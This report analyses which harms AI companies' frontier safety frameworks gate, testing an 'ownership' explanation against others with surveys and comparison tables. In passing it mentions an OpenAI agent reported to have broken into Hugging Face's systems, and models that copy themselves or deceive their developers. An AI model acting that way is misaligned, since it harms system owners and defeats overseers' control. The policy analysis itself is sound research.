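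Nobody has complete records of the cases. The victims are in different hospitals and countries, and their doctors may not have written down that a chatbot was involved. The developer has the conversations and could see warning signs in them before any hospital did, but it doesn't learn what happened to most people afterwards. The argument that a company can correct a diffuse harm in time therefore assumes that someone is counting the cases, and on the ownership view, nobody does this for a harm without an owner.

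### Psychological and systemic harm

The criterion of measurability gets some support from people outside AI companies. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of York, start from system safety, a discipline that became widespread in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Its practitioners have traditionally tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues want them to include psychological harm when they assess AI, but not systemic harm, which is broad damage to communities and social structures. Their examples of systemic harm include discrimination by algorithms and the erosion of democratic norms.

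Their first, practical reason is that safety assessors have little hope of estimating how likely systemic harms are, because these harms are indirect, slow to appear and influenced by politics, culture and the economy. Fearnley and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that such harms are in a sense "non-testable" because nobody can identify them directly from a model's outputs. They also worry that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would become overloaded and lose its meaning.

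They consider psychological harm more tractable. Psychologists have questionnaires for measuring distress, and legislators already treat mental injury as a matter of safety. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as physical or psychological. To show how an assessment might work, Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering. The unwanted event, here toxic output from a chatbot, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as a developer's failure to monitor the system, go on the left, and its consequences, from minor upset to serious psychological harm, go on the right. Preventive controls, such as more adversarial testing, go between the causes and the event. Controls that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot, go between the event and its consequences.

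The diagram organises the problem but has no probabilities, so a developer could not use it alone to decide whether to hold back a model. Elsewhere, the paper mentions a more persuasive test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave three chatbots a set of prompts about eating disorders, and the chatbots promoted the disorders in response to 23% of them. The prompts included slang such as "thinspiration", so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But a developer could set a limit for a result like this and refuse to release a model that exceeded it.

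So the York argument supports only part of the developers' case. If Fearnley and colleagues are right, a framework can reasonably leave out the erosion of democracy on grounds of measurability, but not delusions or eating disorders. The injuries in the worked example are diffuse but not systemic in the York sense, because each happens to a particular person whom a psychologist could examine. To justify leaving them out, a developer has to rely on severity or on the possibility of correcting the problem later.

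Fearnley and colleagues also set a deliberately low threshold for psychological harm, which includes frustration and sadness. They can do this because in their discipline a safe system can still carry risks, as long as those risks are acceptable. Someone still has to decide how much distress is acceptable, and for chatbots the companies have mostly made that decision so far.

OpenAI makes its own testability argument about harmful manipulation, which European rules require it to address. In its governance framework, it says that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible for organised propaganda, since a single post can look harmless and the campaign is visible only in how thousands of posts spread. It is less convincing for a chatbot that flatters one user, because the transcript contains the whole interaction.

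### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe can build up from smaller harms. She contrasts decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys or cripples civilisation, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions interact over years. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, economic upheaval and insecure computer systems each weaken people's trust in institutions and the institutions' ability to cope, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

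Her argument depends on the harms interacting. In the worked example they only add up, and 5,200 injuries a year would never end civilisation. But if the same chatbots also persuaded many people that public health officials were lying, a later pandemic would kill more people, and an assessor who had examined distrust and disease separately would have underestimated both.

Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how likely such a collapse is, so it can't show that accumulative risks deserve as much attention as biological weapons. But it does show that a harm may fail the test of severity only because assessors look at it in isolation. It also reveals a different gap in OpenAI's criteria from the one in the worked example. Such a collapse would be severe and irremediable, but it fails the criterion of measurability because no test of one model before release could detect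 a process that involves many models, several companies and the condition of a whole society.

On that point she and the York researchers may both be right, because the worst dangers aren't necessarily the ones engineers can test for. A developer could fairly reply that a capability threshold is the wrong tool. If no single model causes the collapse, holding back any one of them may do little good, and the sensible response is for someone to monitor society as a whole and act when several trends worsen together. But an AI company has neither the authority nor the information to do this, and the reply leaves open who has both.

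### Leaving harms to others

The developers' third argument is that a safety framework should cover only what no other policy or institution handles. Fearnley and colleagues quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who uses the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination at work and help laid-off workers. Its inspectors would presumably have less time for dangerous machinery, and other bodies already exist to deal with those problems.

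One meaning of "handled elsewhere" is that another policy of the same company applies, as when Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy. That policy mainly tells customers what they may not do with a model. A man who asks a chatbot whether his neighbours are spying on him has broken no rule, so enforcing those rules would not protect him. Research on societal impacts might detect cases like his, but neither the research nor the Usage Policy makes a model's release depend on the findings.

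Division of labour may instead mean that an outside institution is responsible for the harm. This stronger version works for workplace safety because the other agencies have both duties and powers, which makes them risk owners. The argument therefore relies on the same fact as the ownership view but is used to support the opposite conclusion. If frameworks can safely leave out harms that have owners elsewhere, they should concentrate on the harms that nobody owns.

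AI self-improvement fits that prediction well because it has no long-standing outside owner. Cyberattacks do not fit it, because OpenAI tracks cybersecurity and gates its models on it even though the risk already had outside owners. Before any safety framework existed, hospitals, banks and power companies employed chief information security officers, and governments had agencies to warn them.

A defender of the developers can answer that these officers control only part of the problem. None of them can stop the release of a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them, so the developer must do what only it can. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to the case of the chatbot and the delusion, since the man's doctor cannot retrain the model. If developers must cover whatever they alone control, division of labour no longer explains why one harm has a gate and the other does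 not, and the explanation has to rest on severity.

Nuclear weapons fit the developers' view much better. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a list for further research, although the possible harm is severe. It pointed out that building a weapon would require fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and that laws control access to the information and equipment. Governments have owned this risk for decades, more firmly than almost any other, so a simple version of the ownership view predicts that OpenAI would set a threshold for it.

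OpenAI also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard for a company to measure. On the ownership view, an owner's records help a developer design tests, but here the risk is hard to measure partly because the owner keeps much of that material from the developer.

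## The view that state interests and professional culture decide

Nuclear weapons fit the ownership view badly because the owner is a state that shares little of what it knows. Some critics start with the state instead, arguing that a harm enters the frameworks when it matters to governments and large companies, whether or not anyone has to answer for it. Others attribute the choice of harms to the small professional community that drew up the first lists and had worried about certain dangers for years. Critics often combine the two explanations, although they imply that different groups took up the dangers first.

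### Risk management that suits powerful organizations

In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang compare official schemes for managing AI risk. They ask what each scheme protects, whom it puts in charge, which tools it favours and where it expects people to intervene. Their answers to the first two questions are roughly these:

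| Scheme | Protects | Puts in charge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rights, safety, democracy and the environment | Companies that provide or deploy AI systems |
| US guidance to federal agencies (2024, reissued 2025) | The public's rights and safety in particular uses of AI | The agency that uses the system |
| Framework of NIST, the US standards institute (2023) | Safety and trustworthiness, from the data to the final use | Anyone who designs, deploys, evaluates or uses AI |
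| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | The public's rights and safety | The AI companies that signed |
| Research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Security, including against cyber misuse | Mainly model developers, whose safeguards the institute studies |

The aims are broad, but the organization that builds or uses an AI system usually judges how risky it is. The EU AI Act requires an outside assessor only when the AI is itself a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, so a company that sells hiring software does its own assessment.

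Mulligan and colleagues argue that the aims narrow in practice. NIST's framework covers how a whole organization behaves, but NIST's later work mostly concerns testing and securing models. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they looked at weapons, hacking and software engineering, and relied mainly on the industry's standard benchmarks.

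The essay's explanation comes partly from the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that companies interpret new duties to fit their existing routines and staff. A company full of engineers who test models will treat risk as something a model test can find. The resulting practices, in the essay's words, "fit the workflows and expertise of powerful entities".

This explains a preference for certain methods better than a preference for certain harms. But methods can also limit which harms a framework lists, because a process built on model tests leaves out harms that those tests miss. On this account, how measurable a harm is depends partly on the company, though developers describe measurability as a property of the harm. A company that employed more psychologists than security engineers might find delusions easier to measure than intrusions. The influence also runs mostly from companies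 to governments, since the public institutes borrowed the companies' methods. The essay is therefore better evidence for the power of large firms than for that of states.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that no taxonomy of risks is neutral, because an institution with its own incentives decides what to name. Companies write taxonomies to set priorities and satisfy regulators. When outsiders adopt the same terms, the companies gain influence over which risks everyone else worries about. Words such as "mitigation" and "safeguard" also direct attention to what engineers can do to a model. A human rights approach would instead focus on what AI is doing to people now, who is accountable, and what remedy a victim can get. Under that approach, the man with the delusion would have a claim even if nobody else had suffered the same injury.

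Domino and Weedon's example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. News reports described a "rogue" agent, and an independent investigation treated governance as out of scope, although it listed several human design decisions that contributed to the break-in. The example suggests that the ownership view may reverse cause and effect, since Domino and Weedon think the way people define a risk helps determine who is accountable for it. But the example is about how people discuss an incident, so it can't show why a company set a particular threshold.

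In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the harsher argument that AI companies defend themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, much as cigarette companies in the 1950s responded to damaging evidence by calling for more research. But it is hard to see why OpenAI would interrupt training for two weeks over a cybersecurity threshold if the frameworks were only a diversion. A company might still find rules about future dangers easier to accept than rules about the product it sells today.

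### What follows from calling something a security threat

In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization, a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of security. Somebody with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains permission to use measures, such as secrecy, that ordinary politics would not allow. Like Douglas and Wildavsky's account of blame, the theory is about which dangers people act on and leaves open whether those dangers are real.

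In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. Some texts used the language of threat, naming an enemy and calling for urgent action. Others used the language of risk, which concerns possible future harm and favours precaution and regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its report. Militarization accounted for 10.7% of the coded passages in that report and regulation for 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.6% for militarization and 20.3% for regulation.

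Many scientists' statements went further and described humanity as under threat. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites a speech in the European Parliament that echoed this statement.

The argument from state interests fits biological weapons because they threaten states as well as individuals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that several governments might restrict what AI models can do in biology because each wants to keep its monopoly on force. It would be much harder to persuade people that one man's delusion endangers the state.

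Securitization can also help explain why companies set gates for some harms and only monitor others. In ordinary politics, people trade a harm off against other goods, which is roughly what a company does when it monitors a harm and keeps selling the product. A gate suspends that trade-off. Governments can do the same, as when a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to new models in June 2026. But governments that share a language of security don't necessarily adopt the same rules. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found that the United States, the EU and China talk about AI safety and risk in similar terms but regulate in fundamentally different ways.

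A focus on security also affects how people add up harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr distinguished the chance of one event that kills many people from each person's yearly chance of dying. He thought that autocratic governments and military organizations gave too much weight to the large event because they wanted to preserve the regime, while democracies used both measures. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have pushed American policy to focus on the large event by invoking an arms race with China and the risk of extinction, without any democratic decision to do so.

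California's single-incident rule measures harm by the size of one event. Measuring it by the risk to each individual would not necessarily produce a gate for the chatbot that injures 100 people a week. If the chatbot had a billion users, 5,200 injuries a year would be about five per million users. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths per million people per year and a much stricter target for designers. Even if each injury counted as a death, the chatbot would be well within the limit, though it would miss the target. Someone would still have to decide whether the limit or the target should apply to chatbots.

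### The community behind the list

The explanation from professional culture starts with careers and friendships. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It formed from the early 2000s among people interested in existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

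Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. If she later helps write her employer's safety framework, she will already have a list of dangers in mind.

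Some of those dangers began as philosophical ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people. The influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into tasks for engineers. For example, its problem of "negative side effects" is related to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense.

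In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Governments were starting to take an interest, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it.

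That November, Lazar helped to organise a meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). An account from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society called the absence of community advocacy groups from much AI safety work "a notable omission".

Later writers have looked at the community's money and personal ties. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR, which wrote about responsible scaling policies in 2023, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had worked at OpenAI and later became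 head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These links are good evidence that one community had the opportunity to shape both the frameworks and the government's tests, but they can't show that people with other backgrounds would have chosen different harms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the worry about a closed group by proposing a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims.

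The newest evidence comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, and only 11% mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

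Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from developers' frameworks and the field's own research agendas, which partly determined this result. They therefore checked the wording of abstracts separately from the classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.

By their count, only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods of controlling them. Most of the others tried to interpret models, attack them or train them to behave. This is a problem for the cultural explanation, because companies that copied the priorities of published research would have written quite different frameworks. The community may have passed on its concerns through forums, nonprofits and hiring instead, as the work of Ahmed and colleagues suggests, but counting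 conference papers can't test that.

### Outside experts, slow governments and the question of origins

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a much wider group of experts now ranks the same dangers highly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Assuming no additional safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about the same for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

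The experts only partly endorse the frameworks' list. They put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18%, and false information came fifth in expected severity, but neither is among the dangers on which most frameworks agree. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th in severity but eighth when the experts named their greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues recruited people for their knowledge of AI, not for their distance from the safety community, so the survey doesn't show what complete outsiders would choose.

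The timing also counts against the idea that governments supplied the list. An AI professor told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded research on AI alignment as "very fringe". The National Security Commission finished its work at least two years before Biden's order and devoted much of its report to rivalry with China. Biden's order named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. By then, according to Ahmed and colleagues, policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to the AI safety community for solutions.

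This suggests that the community raised the dangers and governments followed, although a count of references to China can't prove that the commission overlooked biological weapons. Governments had also feared those weapons for decades and negotiated a treaty against them. But they were late to adopt the idea that an AI model could help someone make such a weapon. State interests may therefore explain why that idea spread further than the community's other worries, even if they don't explain where it came from.

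A danger is just as real if a small group noticed it first. The test results that led companies to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 don't depend on anyone's views about the distant future. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI counts as AI safety. Work on weapons and work on delusions both qualify under that definition, whoever started them. The community's history is more relevant to what the frameworks leave out, because people are less likely to examine a danger that none of their colleagues study.

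### Cases that separate power from ownership

All of the explanations predict a threshold for cyberattacks, so such a threshold is weak evidence for any one view. At a large bank, for example, the chief information security officer has to answer for a break-in, the bank is rich and influential, the state treats payments as essential, and AI safety researchers worry about cyberattacks. The ownership view and the explanation based on power predict different things when someone has to answer for a harm but has little influence, or when influential people face a harm that nobody has to manage.

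A head teacher is an owner with little influence. Like the hospital's CISO, she has a duty to protect others, in her case pupils, and can ban a chatbot from her institution's devices, but an AI company has much less reason to fear her. Harm to pupils would be expected to be treated as strictly as an equally severe harm to a hospital if ownership is decisive, and less strictly if power is.

Images of child sexual abuse are a real case of this kind. In the United States, experts at the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children identify illegal images and share digital fingerprints of them so that online platforms can remove copies. Mulligan and colleagues present this as a model of how outside expertise can work with companies' engineering. The center is close to being a risk owner, but it has no authority over the release of an AI model. StopNCII does similar work for adults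 whose intimate images someone has shared without consent. Victims trust it, but it has even less formal authority than the center.

AI companies have made promises about sexual abuse involving adults' images but have not set a capability threshold for it. In 2024 several made voluntary commitments to keep such images out of their training data and to test their models for the problem. In 2025 Congress required platforms to remove the images after a victim complains. The absence of a threshold fits both the view based on power and OpenAI's severity criterion.

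Fake videos of politicians are the opposite case. Legislators have great influence over AI companies, and a convincing fake could end a career, but no officer has both the duty and the authority to protect all of them. If the interests of powerful people decide which harms the frameworks cover, this harm should be included before anyone is responsible for it. The ownership view predicts that it will be left out until someone is.

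Loss of control over an AI system can be used to test the influence of professional culture separately from that of ownership and state interests. No outside body has long owned this risk, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not find the scientists' language of global catastrophe in the American government documents they studied. But the AI safety community had worried about loss of control for about two decades, and most frameworks now cover it, as the cultural explanation predicts. The developers' criterion of severity predicts this too, so a better test would be an equally severe harm that the community has neglected.

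## Whether the harms in the frameworks are the harms that have owners

The ownership view predicts that companies set thresholds mainly for harms that someone outside the company already had to answer for. Testing this means comparing the harms that companies cover with the harms that had outside owners before the first framework appeared.

### What six companies cover

The table below compares six companies' frameworks on eleven harms. A harm is gated if the framework ties release or further development to a capability threshold. It is monitored if the company describes tracking or researching it, either in the framework or in an account of what it handles elsewhere, but sets no such rule.

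| Harm | Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, v2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, v3.0 (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | Microsoft (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Monitored | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated | Gated |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Monitored | Monitored | Gated | Absent | Gated | Gated |
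| Loss of control | Monitored | Monitored | Gated | Absent | Gated | Gated |
| Automated AI research | Conditional gate | Gated | Gated | Absent | Gated | Absent |
| Manipulation | Monitored | Monitored | Gated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mental health | Monitored | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Child sexual exploitation | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
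| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Job loss | Monitored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The gates in the last five columns are based on METR's December 2025 comparison. OpenAI still used the same three tracked categories in November 2026, but Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may have revised their frameworks since METR compared them.

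"Absent" is the least certain entry, because a company can work on a harm without mentioning it in a document about catastrophes. US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse images they find, whether or not their frameworks cover them. The table is therefore better evidence about gates than about a company's work as a whole.

Some of the other cells are judgement calls. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage their surroundings in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. But at that threshold, the company plans to describe the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The table counts this as monitoring because it consists of measuring and reporting.

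Anthropic's promises about automated AI research depend on its competitors. If the company has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

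Microsoft's threshold for "advanced autonomy" includes AI research, so it fills two of Microsoft's cells in the table. xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds, but the company says it "may utilize" them. None of the frameworks has a separate threshold for concentration of power. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company justifies partly by the danger of sudden disruptions to the global balance of power.

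### The other frameworks and how well they explain themselves

METR's comparison covers six more companies, with excerpts from all twelve frameworks and a list of the dangers each one addresses. Biological weapons and cyberattacks each appear in eleven. Eight cover either automated AI research or some form of loss of control, such as a model that copies itself to other servers or deceives its developers.

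The International AI Safety Report notes that a minority of frameworks cover discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. On METR's list, these are the frameworks of Cohere, which covers both, and NVIDIA, which covers discrimination. Both companies define discrimination by reference to existing law. Cohere refers to outputs that result in an "illegal discriminatory outcome", and NVIDIA refers to "unlawful discrimination at-scale". This fits the first step of the ownership mechanism, in which an owner supplies the terms for describing a harm. But neither company has capability thresholds for any harm, so discrimination appears only in frameworks without such thresholds. METR describes these frameworks as concerned with risks in particular domains as well as catastrophes.

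*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies for SaferAI. It used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each of the 780 scores came with the passages that supported it and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

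The scores for identifying risks are the most relevant to the choice of harms. They cover how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. The median was 16%, and the combined best practice reached only 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unknown risks. They start with categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and don't describe a process for adding others.

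All twelve frameworks also scored below 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk, often because they used words such as "severe" without a condition that anyone could check. A company that hasn't stated its tolerance can't easily show that one harm exceeds it and another doesn't. These results weaken the developers' claim that they use general criteria to select harms, at least for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published criteria.

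The grades measure what companies have written, not what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI also took its criteria from its own scheme, which borrows from much older industries, so a low score may partly reflect how new the field is. But the finding that companies begin with fixed categories doesn't depend much on how the criteria were weighted.

### Which harms have an outside owner

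In this comparison, a harm has an outside owner if a named office already had a legal duty to prevent that kind of harm, and had to answer to another body for how it did so, before Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The office doesn't need authority over AI.

Five of the eleven harms meet the test. For cyberattacks, New York has required banks and insurers since 2017 to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board. American health and agriculture officials decide which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls radioactive material and answers to Congress. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has enforced the law against discrimination at work since the 1960s. Australia has had a commissioner for children's online safety since 2015, and police forces have a duty to act against the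 sexual exploitation of children.

Loss of control and automated AI research clearly have no owner. Concentration of power probably has none either, because competition authorities deal with power in markets and have no general duty to stop a company or government from gaining too much power over everyone else.

Ownership of the other three harms is less clear. Doctors and health services have duties to people with mental illness, but mostly to treat them, and none had a specific duty to prevent software from making users ill. The US Federal Reserve has a legal duty to promote maximum employment and reports to Congress, but it isn't responsible for protecting any particular job from automation. Since 2021, France has had an office that detects foreign manipulation of online debate, but this covers only one kind of manipulation in one country. In the comparison, all three harms are first treated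 as unowned, then as owned to see what changes.

Saeri and colleagues provide a partial check on this list. They asked 272 experts to rate how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Responsibility combined whether a group ought to take the lead, whether it had the skills and resources, and how far it contributed to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. So did "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and affected members of the public received 2 or 3 on most risks, though the experts judged them the most vulnerable.

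If companies chose harms according to these ratings, their frameworks would cover nearly every harm. The survey therefore can't explain why the frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks but not for discrimination. It also can't confirm that a harm has an owner, because it grouped all regulators into one category and its questions covered who should act, not who is accountable to whom.

But the ratings do show a weakness in the idea that an outside owner is enough. Saeri and colleagues argue that in other dangerous industries, compulsory standards, enforcement and liability connect the people exposed to a risk with the people who can reduce it. They find that these arrangements are new or missing for AI. For example, a regulator may have a duty to prevent discrimination but no practical way to make a developer change its language model.

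### Sorting the eleven harms

The next table combines the two lists. A harm counts as gated if at least three of the six companies gate it. The classification is this report's own.

| | Gated by three or more companies | Gated by fewer than three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside owner | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; nuclear and radiological weapons | Child sexual exploitation; discrimination |
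| No outside owner | Loss of control; automated AI research | Manipulation; mental health; job loss; concentration of power |

Three of the five owned harms are gated, compared with two of the six unowned ones. This difference is in the direction the ownership view predicts, but it is small. Assigning the five gates to the eleven harms at random would give the owned harms three or more gates 39% of the time. The eleven harms also aren't a random sample, since critics discussed some of them because the frameworks leave them out.

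The result also depends on the doubtful cases. If the French office, the health services and the Federal Reserve count as owners of manipulation, mental health and job loss, three of the eight owned harms are gated, compared with two of the three unowned ones, and the pattern reverses. A looser definition of an owner, which supporters of the ownership view might use to explain awkward cases, therefore weakens that view.

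The link between ownership and gating looks stronger if a harm counts as gated only when at least four companies gate it. Nuclear weapons and loss of control then drop out, leaving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and, if Anthropic's conditional gate counts, automated research. With automated research included, two of the five owned harms and one of the six unowned ones are gated. There are so few harms that reclassifying one changes the result, so the table can't show whether ownership matters.

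It is more useful for comparing ownership with a rival explanation, the developers' view, which emphasises harms that are both severe and sudden. Four of the five gated harms could plausibly kill thousands of people in one episode. The fifth, automated research, could do so indirectly if, as Anthropic argues, it would make the other dangers develop very quickly. None of the six ungated harms normally takes that form. This distinction separates all five gated harms from all six ungated ones, which a random split would have a 1 in 462 chance of doing.

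Once harms are divided this way, ownership doesn't help explain which ones have gates. All the sudden, severe harms have them, whether or not anyone owns those harms, and none of the others do. Among the sudden, severe harms, however, companies gate the owned ones more often. The three owned harms have 14 of a possible 18 gates, while the two unowned harms have six or seven of a possible 12, depending on whether Anthropic's conditional gate is counted. Ownership may therefore help explain how many companies adopt a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold exists.

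The rival explanation's success is somewhat suspect because companies were already tracking several of these harms when they published their criteria. Severity also seems less decisive if slow harms count. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe within five years, assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts put it at 11% for inequality and unemployment, 11% for concentrated power, and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. Unemployment could count as a catastrophe through financial losses alone, and different experts may have imagined different policies. But if the ratings are even roughly right, suddenness explains the distinction between gated and ungated harms better than severity does.

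### Loss of control and automated research

These two harms are the clearest counterexamples to the ownership view, because several companies gate them although neither had an outside owner.

A supporter could reply that the thresholds are weak. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. A threshold without a known safeguard offers less protection than the filters companies use against biological weapons. On this reading, companies can name a harm that has no owner, but nobody outside has pressed them to prepare for it. A simpler explanation for the lack of safeguards is that nobody yet knows how to control a system that is trying to deceive its overseers.

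Automated research provides better evidence for part of the ownership mechanism. No outside office supplied a definition, so Anthropic had to write its own, and it revised the wording in April and again in July 2026. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the speed of progress and seems likely to accelerate it further.

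Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows by a factor of 3 and better algorithms give another factor of 3, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed would then give an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81. Under the July revision, a model hasn't reached the threshold if AI speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down and the overall rate stays the same.

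Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it said that ruling out that new models had crossed the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept the threshold even though the harm has neither an owner nor a dependable test, which counts against both the developers' argument from testability and the ownership view.

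Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. In a June 2026 proposal to governments, Anthropic described a government agency that would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The proposal's list of incidents included loss of control that causes death or injury. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for loss of control before it asked for an outside owner, which is the reverse of the order that the ownership view predicts.

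### Discrimination and child sexual exploitation

Here the misfit is the other way round, because both harms have well-established owners and no gate at any of the six companies.

Discrimination has an owner, but the owner's powers mostly reach the developer's customers rather than the developer. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down women who have taken time off to care for children. An employment regulator can investigate the employer, who chose the tool and made the hiring decision. The developer is less directly involved and can argue that it never saw the job or the applicants.

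The ownership view could accommodate this case by requiring that the owner be able to hold the developer responsible. This amendment is reasonable and matches the last step of the mechanism, in which the owner blames the developer. But it would also have to apply to cyberattacks. A hospital's CISO has no legal power over an AI company, and after a break-in the hospital has to explain itself to a regulator, much as the employer does. If companies don't gate discrimination because its owner can't hold the developer responsible, it is unclear why five of the six gate cyberattacks.

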